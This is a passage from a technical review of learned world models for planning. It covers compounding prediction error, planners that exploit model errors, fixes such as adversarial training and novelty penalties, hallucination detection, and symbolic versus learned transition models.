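The best adapted model, Wan, also responded correctly to changes in the shaking. When Li, Wang and colleagues halved, replaced or stopped the earthquake halfway through a video, Wan followed the true motion closely in 60 of 63 cases. The shaking is similar to an action, but it came from earthquake records and building models, so it didn't depend on how the lamp was swinging. The training data therefore had none of the close coupling between state and action found in expert recordings.

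Contact remained difficult. When a version of Wan learned to show a block rocking on the floor, the block lost only 31% as much rotation speed at each impact as it should have. Even with true past frames supplied throughout the video, it lost less than half as much as it should have. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that impacts are hard to learn because they are so brief. *Principia* (2026), a set of physics tests for video generators, also contains examples of implausible motion after collisions, although one generated video correctly showed a solid cylinder rolling down ahead of a hollow one.

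### Noticing an impossible transition

A result from August 2026 seems to contradict some of these failures. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, tested whether latent world models register impossible events as surprising. They measured a model's error on a real transition and then corrupted the transition in one of two ways. In the first, they replaced the action with one from another clip but kept the recorded outcome. In the second, they kept the prediction but replaced the outcome with a frame from another clip, as if the scene had jumped. The surprise ratio is the error after the corruption divided by the error before it:

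| Task and model | Wrong action | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, LeWorldModel | 152 | 1,246 |
| Push-T, Boylan and Hokamp's model | 10 | 40 |
| Cube, LeWorldModel | 274 | 835 |
| Cube, Boylan and Hokamp's model | 82 | 434 |

In every row, the corrupted version had the larger error in at least 99.95% of clips. The sizes of the ratios can't be compared between models, because a model with a very small normal error will have a large ratio even if its dynamics are no better. But the first column does show that the models use their actions, since a model that ignored them would score 1.

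The test with a wrong action is a form of the action-shuffle score, so it can't tell whether the prediction moves to the right place. In the scalar example, let the state and the recorded action both be 1, so that the recorded outcome is 0.9. Now replace the action with −1:

| Model | Prediction for action −1 | Distance from recorded outcome | Distance from true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5z + 0.4a (true) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
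| 1.3z − 0.4a (wrong) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Surprise would be the same under both models, even though one is exactly right and the other reverses the action's effect. The test with a wrong outcome is even weaker, because a model that ignored the action and predicted 0.9z would also pass it.

Boylan and Hokamp claim only that the models are sensitive to impossible transitions, and say their test doesn't establish physical reasoning outside the training distribution. Planning needs more than this sensitivity, because a planner has to rank hundreds of actions by their outcomes, most of which are physically possible. LeWorldModel could therefore flag nearly every corrupted Push-T clip and still reach the goal in only 27% of Avoid-T trials.

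## Thin data, long rollouts and planners that exploit errors

A dynamics model can be nearly right at every step and still be very wrong after fifty, because each error carries over into the next prediction. Planning can make this worse, since a planner picks the action sequence with the best predicted result, which may look good only because the prediction is wrong.

### How a small error grows

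A deterministic system has sensitivity K if taking the same action in two states a distance d apart leads to next states at most K × d apart. K is below 1 for a room with a thermostat, because the temperature drifts back to the same setting from any start, and above 1 for a pole balanced on end, because a slight lean grows.

Let e be the model's largest error on a single step, and let dₙ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after n steps. On the next step, the model can add a new error of up to e, and the dynamics can stretch the old error to K × dₙ:

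dₙ₊₁ ≤ K dₙ + e

The rollout starts from a real state, so d₀ = 0. Applying the inequality n times gives

dₙ ≤ e(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

For e = 0.01, the bound comes to:

| Sensitivity K | After 5 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 11.6 |

K is a Lipschitz constant, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that it is central to multi-step prediction error. The bound is a worst case, since errors in opposite directions can cancel, but a model can reach it. If the true mechanism is s′ = 1.1s + a and the model always predicts a next state that is 0.01 too high, the error after 50 steps is the 11.6 in the table.

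A LeWorldModel plan is five steps long, and over that length the three values of K give similar results. The size of e matters much more. K can also vary from place to place. A tiny difference in position can determine whether the agent touches the block, so one step at the edge of contact can turn a negligible error into a large one.

A low training loss does not ensure a small e, because the loss is an average over recorded states and actions, whereas e is a maximum over those in the rollout. Suppose a model is wrong by 0.01 on 99.9% of the recorded cases and by 5 on the rest. Its average error is 0.015, but a rollout that reaches one of the bad cases is wrong by 5 from then on, or by more if K is above 1.

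The two usual proofs differ slightly in where e must hold. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), K describes the real system, and e must hold at the states the model predicts. In *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), K describes the learned model, and e must hold at the real states the actions would lead to. The planner's actions determine both sets of states, and neither set has to be close to the recordings.

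### Searching for favourable errors

Suppose 300 candidate plans have the same true cost, and the model's estimate of each plan's cost contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which is typically about 2.9σ too low. With 9,000 plans, it is about 3.8σ too low. Searching more plans therefore tends to lower the chosen plan's estimated cost without lowering its true cost.

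Some plans are better than others, so part of a plan's predicted advantage is usually real. But a network's errors are correlated across similar plans, so the cross-entropy method can shift its whole Gaussian towards a region where the model predicts outcomes that are too good.

Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines it as a value inversion, in which the model ranks two policies in the wrong order. The paper also points out that controllers optimised in hand-built simulators have long exploited differences between the simulator and real physics, so the problem is not limited to learned models.

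The best-known early case comes from the fireball game of Ha and Schmidhuber. In their first experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from shooting during some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that such policies usually fail because they visit states far from the training data. Their controller also received the model's internal state as input, which made the model easier to manipulate.

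Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into each sampled prediction. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and compared its average survival time in the model and in the real game, where an episode lasts at most 2,100 steps:

| Temperature | In the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
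| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with almost perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. In the top row, at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did, so any policy would have scored well without exploiting the model's errors. Exploitation better describes the result at 1.00, where the controller faced fireballs but still did better in the model than in the game.

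### Planning by gradient

The cross-entropy method only compares the costs of sampled plans. A gradient-based planner calculates how a slight change in each action would affect the cost, then adjusts the whole plan to lower it. This takes far fewer rollouts, but it also exploits the model's errors more.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the effect with DINO-WM, the world model with a pretrained image encoder. They defined the model-simulator gap as

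Δ = distance to the goal after executing the plan − distance to the goal that the model predicts

On 50 new trajectories in a maze, the gradient-based planner steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the real one, so the gap between them grew. With the cross-entropy method, there was practically no gap.

Agrawal and colleagues considered two explanations. The planner might be reaching states that the training data don't cover, or the cost might vary so unevenly with the actions that the planner gets stuck in misleading dips. They designed a remedy for each. For the first, they ran the planner, executed its plans in the simulator and retrained the model on the true results. For the second, they used adversarial training, which shifts each recorded state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, and then trains the model to predict the original next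 state anyway. These are the planning success rates over 50 trials, in per cent:

| | Push-T | Maze | Two rooms | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient planning, original model | 76 | 68 | 80 | 42 |
| Gradient planning, retrained on the planner's trajectories | 76 | 88 | 80 | not tested |
| Gradient planning, adversarial training | 92 | 98 | 96 | 76 |
| Cross-entropy method, original model | 92 | 92 | 82 | 66 |

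Retraining on trajectories produced by the planner helped only in the maze. Adversarial training helped on every task, and with it gradient planning roughly matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. It also raised LeWorldModel's success rate with gradient planning from 72% to 82% on Push-T.

Strictly speaking, the adversarial examples are false, because a slightly different push has a slightly different result. They add no facts about the environment, yet on Push-T they helped more than training on 6,000 real trajectories that the planner had produced. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data are not necessarily the cause of the gap, and that the smoothness of the model matters more. The evidence is good but limited, because they trained on the planner's trajectories for only one pass, and earlier systems such as PlaNet gained a lot from collecting such data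 repeatedly.

A failed plan can also be the planner's fault. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) splits a planner's failure rate into two parts:

failure rate = model error + search error

Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach using only the model's own scores and the same amount of computation, and any failures above that rate are search error. With the same model on Push-T, gradient planning failed in 24% of trials and the cross-entropy method in 8%. If both had used the same amount of computation, at least 16 of those 24 percentage points would be search error. The cross-entropy method used much more computation, so this split is only approximate, but the results show that a model can be good enough for one planner and not for another.

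The cross-entropy method can also exploit model errors. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes a test that runs a planner once and executes its current plan after every round of refinement. With the standard planner, further rounds improved the predicted result but worsened the real one. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The paper proposes adding a small network that estimates the sum of the actions in each block from the predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose action sums differ from these estimates.

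*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found less cause for concern, with no sign that a planner combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. It compared the predicted reward of executed plans with the reward that followed. Every planner was too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The paper attributes the optimism to how it trained its estimate of later rewards, which is biased towards high values by design. An error that is the same for every plan does not change how the planner ranks them.

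### Failures without long rollouts or optimism

Some failures that look like accumulated error or exploitation have other causes. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a widely used method, trains a policy mostly on short imagined rollouts that each start from a recorded state. It does well on the simulated robots in OpenAI Gym, but on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine, it did no better than a random policy.

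Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, looked for the cause using single-step rollouts, so errors could not accumulate. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, they found two faults in how the model learned.

The first concerned the reward. MBPO's network predicts the change in state and the reward under a single loss. If the state changes are typically 100 times as large as the reward, a 1% error in them adds as much to the loss as ignoring the reward. So the network predicted rewards close to zero, even for recorded steps where they were clearly positive. Since 95% of the policy's training examples were synthetic, the policy got almost no signal that standing up was rewarded. This error is the opposite of the kind a policy exploits, because the model underestimated the reward.

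The second fault was predicting the change in state, as Nagabandi and colleagues had done, instead of the next state. This made the model's predictions on this task much more uncertain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil put the rewards and states on a common scale and had the network predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but together they produced better policies on five of the seven tasks than the same reinforcement learning method without a model, and did no harm on the six Gym tasks.

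The two remaining tasks involve a hopping robot. One of its sensors measures contact force, which jumps when the foot lands, and the model's smooth Gaussian predictions fit these jumps poorly. With that sensor removed, the repaired method matched the model-free one at standing but not at hopping.

None of these repairs needed data from new situations. An engineer who blamed the failures on thin data might have collected far more recordings and trained on them with the same faulty loss.

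### Keeping the planner close to its data

Several methods discourage the planner from using the model's gaps but don't fill them. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, lists ensembles of models, short rollouts that start from real data, and penalties for uncertain predictions. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data. Where their predictions disagree, the data probably don't determine the answer.

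Agreement between models in an ensemble is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the earlier example where the behaviour policy always chose a = z, ten linear models that all started with both weights at zero would make the same wrong prediction for the action −z. Ensembles rely on random differences between their networks to reveal gaps in the data, and those differences may be too small.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two methods that use ensembles to screen MBPO's synthetic data. One kept only the less uncertain half of the predictions and lowered their rewards in proportion to their uncertainty. The other rejected every prediction above an uncertainty threshold. On the humanoid task, both methods did no better than a random policy because even the confident predictions contained the wrong reward. Their performance recovered once the model was repaired.

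Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a separate network to detect unfamiliar states. It compresses a latent state and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it learns only from the world model's own training images, it should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The planner adds the reconstruction error r of every predicted state to the cost of a plan:

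cost = distance to the goal + w × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

They tested this in three simulated tasks where a robot arm arranges loose grains, a rope or a cloth. The training sets were deliberately small, with 100, 1,000 and 100 trajectories of random actions. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five scenes:

| Task | No penalty (w = 0) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
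|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The headline results use the best penalty weight for each task, which slightly exaggerates the benefit. Still, 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty did better than planning without one. The gain was small for the grains and large for the cloth, though five scenes is a small sample.

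The detector can miss errors because it checks the predicted state but not the action that led to it. A model fitted to the sensible driver's log might predict that braking hard on ice stops the car before the line. A stopped car is a familiar state, so the detector would not flag the prediction.

None of these penalties can distinguish an unfamiliar combination that the model would predict correctly, such as the new routes through free space in *AnyGoal*, from one that it would get wrong. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their penalty is biased against unseen states, and *SAFER* notes that staying where the model is reliable gives up any improvement beyond that region.

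### Filling the gaps with data

The alternative is to find where the model fails and collect data there. The largest study of this kind is Hansen and Wang's *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026). They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. Their dataset has 65,600 trajectories, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks that include walking, handling objects and arcade games. The trajectories come from experts, experts with added noise, random actions and people at a keyboard. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

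They distinguish three types of failure:

- Perceptual: the encoder misreads the picture before any prediction. Shown a new maze, it may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from training.
- Action-marginalised: the model predicts a plausible future that hardly depends on the action.
- Scene-diverging: a longer rollout arrives at something impossible, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point.

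They identify the second type with an action-shuffle test, which divides the model's error with shuffled actions by its normal error. A ratio below 1.1 means that the actions have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that can be computed without knowing the true outcome. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction changes while the model is still refining it. The third is how much predictions vary when the model repeats them with different random numbers. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the usual amount of motion in the scene. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error. The sequences came from all 200 training tasks, so part of the correlation may only reflect differences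 in difficulty between tasks.

They compared the signals with simpler ones on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection:

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Change after decoding and encoding | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Instability during refinement | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Spread between random repeats | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
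| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Motion alone detected diverging scenes about as well as the new signals did. The measures in the last two rows come closest to capturing how much data the model had, and they were the weakest predictors of divergence. The view that thin data cause hallucination therefore has less support than the correlation of 0.80 might suggest, though these results don't refute it, since both measures of coverage are crude.

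### What retraining changed on unseen tasks

On the ten unseen tasks, planning with the model scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.118 for random actions. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways and retrained the model on them. In the "self-chosen" version, the planner searched for trajectories where the first warning signal was high and executed them.

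The table gives picture quality in decibels, where 10 more means a squared error ten times smaller. The rollout column compares the predicted video with a video that just repeats the last real frame, so a negative number is worse than predicting no change:

| New data | Parts retrained | Picture quality, no prediction | Rollout gain | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
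| Random actions | dynamics | 17.2 | −11.3 | not reported |
| Random actions | dynamics and encoder | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Self-chosen | dynamics and encoder | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | dynamics and encoder | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | dynamics and encoder | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All kinds | dynamics and encoder | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Retraining the dynamics alone barely improved the rollouts. Retraining the image encoder and decoder as well, on the same data, improved them by a further 14 decibels. Much of the failure on unseen tasks therefore came from perception, because the model was making predictions from an inaccurate encoding of the scene.

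The dynamics may have improved more than the second row suggests. The rollout score compares images, and the old decoder reconstructed these tasks badly even when there was nothing to predict, so better dynamics could hardly have raised the score. The action-shuffle ratio, which Hansen and Wang calculate on latent states, rose from 1.29 to 1.73 when they retrained only the dynamics, and to 2.00 when they also retrained the encoder.

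Retraining on random actions made the images in the model's rollouts far more accurate, but its planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. Random actions seldom reach the states that matter for a task. Training on expert data gave almost the same rollout score but a planning score of 0.362. Each planning score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

An encoder trained on a wider range of images might avoid the perceptual failure without recordings from the new tasks. The encoder of the video generator Wan reached 36.6 decibels on the unseen tasks, compared with 17.1 for Hansen and Wang's encoder before retraining. Hansen and Wang did not train a dynamics model with Wan's encoder, so its effect on planning is unknown.

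### New plans and new problems

Planning problems written as text don't require a model to interpret images, and their rules are known exactly. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses nine domains, such as stacking blocks, ferrying cars and delivering packages. A domain sets the rules, and each problem within it specifies the objects, the starting state and the goal. The data contain nearly three million transitions but only 67 problems.

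Their system, EmbedPlan, uses a language model to turn descriptions of the state and the action into lists of numbers. A small network predicts the numbers for the next state, and the system then looks up the closest real state. Shlomi and colleagues counted how often the correct state was among the best five of 128 candidates, which would happen 3.9% of the time by chance:

| Test transitions | Correct state in the top five |
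|---|---|
| From problems seen in training | 99.7% |
| From new problems in a known domain | 54.6% |
| From a domain not seen in training | 6.6% |

They also tested EmbedPlan on whole plans. For new plans in known problems, the correct state ranked in the top five at 51.2% of steps, and 22.6% of plans had it in the top five at every step. The 51.2% is well below 99.7% because the wrong candidates here were states from other good plans, which often differ from the correct state in a single fact. For plans in new problems, the figures fell to 10.1% and 3.3%. EmbedPlan could recombine familiar transitions into new plans fairly well, but little of what it learned transferred to new objects and layouts.

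Looking up a real state after each prediction also kept errors from building up. On the ferry domain, the top prediction was correct at 95.3% of steps when the system received the true state each time, 94.2% when it received its own looked-up state, and 68.3% when it received its raw prediction. The lookup removes a small error completely before the next step. But it needs a list of possible states that includes the right one, and the ferry runs averaged only 2.2 steps.

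To find out why new problems were hard, Shlomi and colleagues kept the small network and changed only how they represented the state. On three domains, EmbedPlan ranked the correct state in the top five for 56.8% of transitions in new problems. Replacing the language model's numbers with counts of short letter sequences raised this to 79.4%. A symbolic learner, which received each state as a list of facts and looked for rules about which facts an action adds or removes, reached 99.8%.

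The symbolic learner used the same recorded transitions, so they contained enough information to predict the new problems. EmbedPlan lacked a way to treat an action on a new object as another use of a familiar rule. In the ferry domain, 57.6% of the test transitions involved a combination of action and object that never occurred in training, but none involved a new type of action.

The comparison favours the symbolic learner in one respect, because the benchmark's states come from exactly the kind of rules that this learner looks for. Descriptions in ordinary prose would be harder for it, because they would not already be divided into facts. The evidence on new problems is also thin, with only one or two held-out problems per domain.

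### Coverage or structure

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is "inherently a data coverage issue". Jing and Boularias also blame gaps in the data, but they think collecting enough data to close every gap is usually impractical and that world models will always have some gaps. If so, a model needs built-in structure that lets it apply what it has learned from recorded combinations to unrecorded ones.

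The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a model's structure determines what its data must cover. If a ferry model treats loading car 3 and loading car 7 as unrelated actions, it needs records of both. A model with one rule for loading any car may need only a few examples. The same holds for a model that predicts each part of a scene only from the parts that affect it.

The evidence here suggests that data coverage is only part of the explanation. Fifty well-chosen trajectories per task improved planning on unseen tasks, which supports Hansen and Wang. But they changed the data and not the model's design, so their experiments can't show how much a better design would have achieved with the old data. In other experiments, adversarial training and a rescaled loss fixed serious failures without extending coverage, and adding 6,000 planner-made trajectories did not improve gradient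 planning on Push-T.

Structure can't replace data entirely either. The symbolic learner had seen every type of action it had to predict. It couldn't have inferred from rules about loading cars what happens when the ferry sinks, so it would still need recorded data on that.

A built-in structure also has to suit the world it describes. Rules that add and remove facts work for ferries and packages, where a car is either on board or not, but are of little use for predicting how far a pushed block slides.
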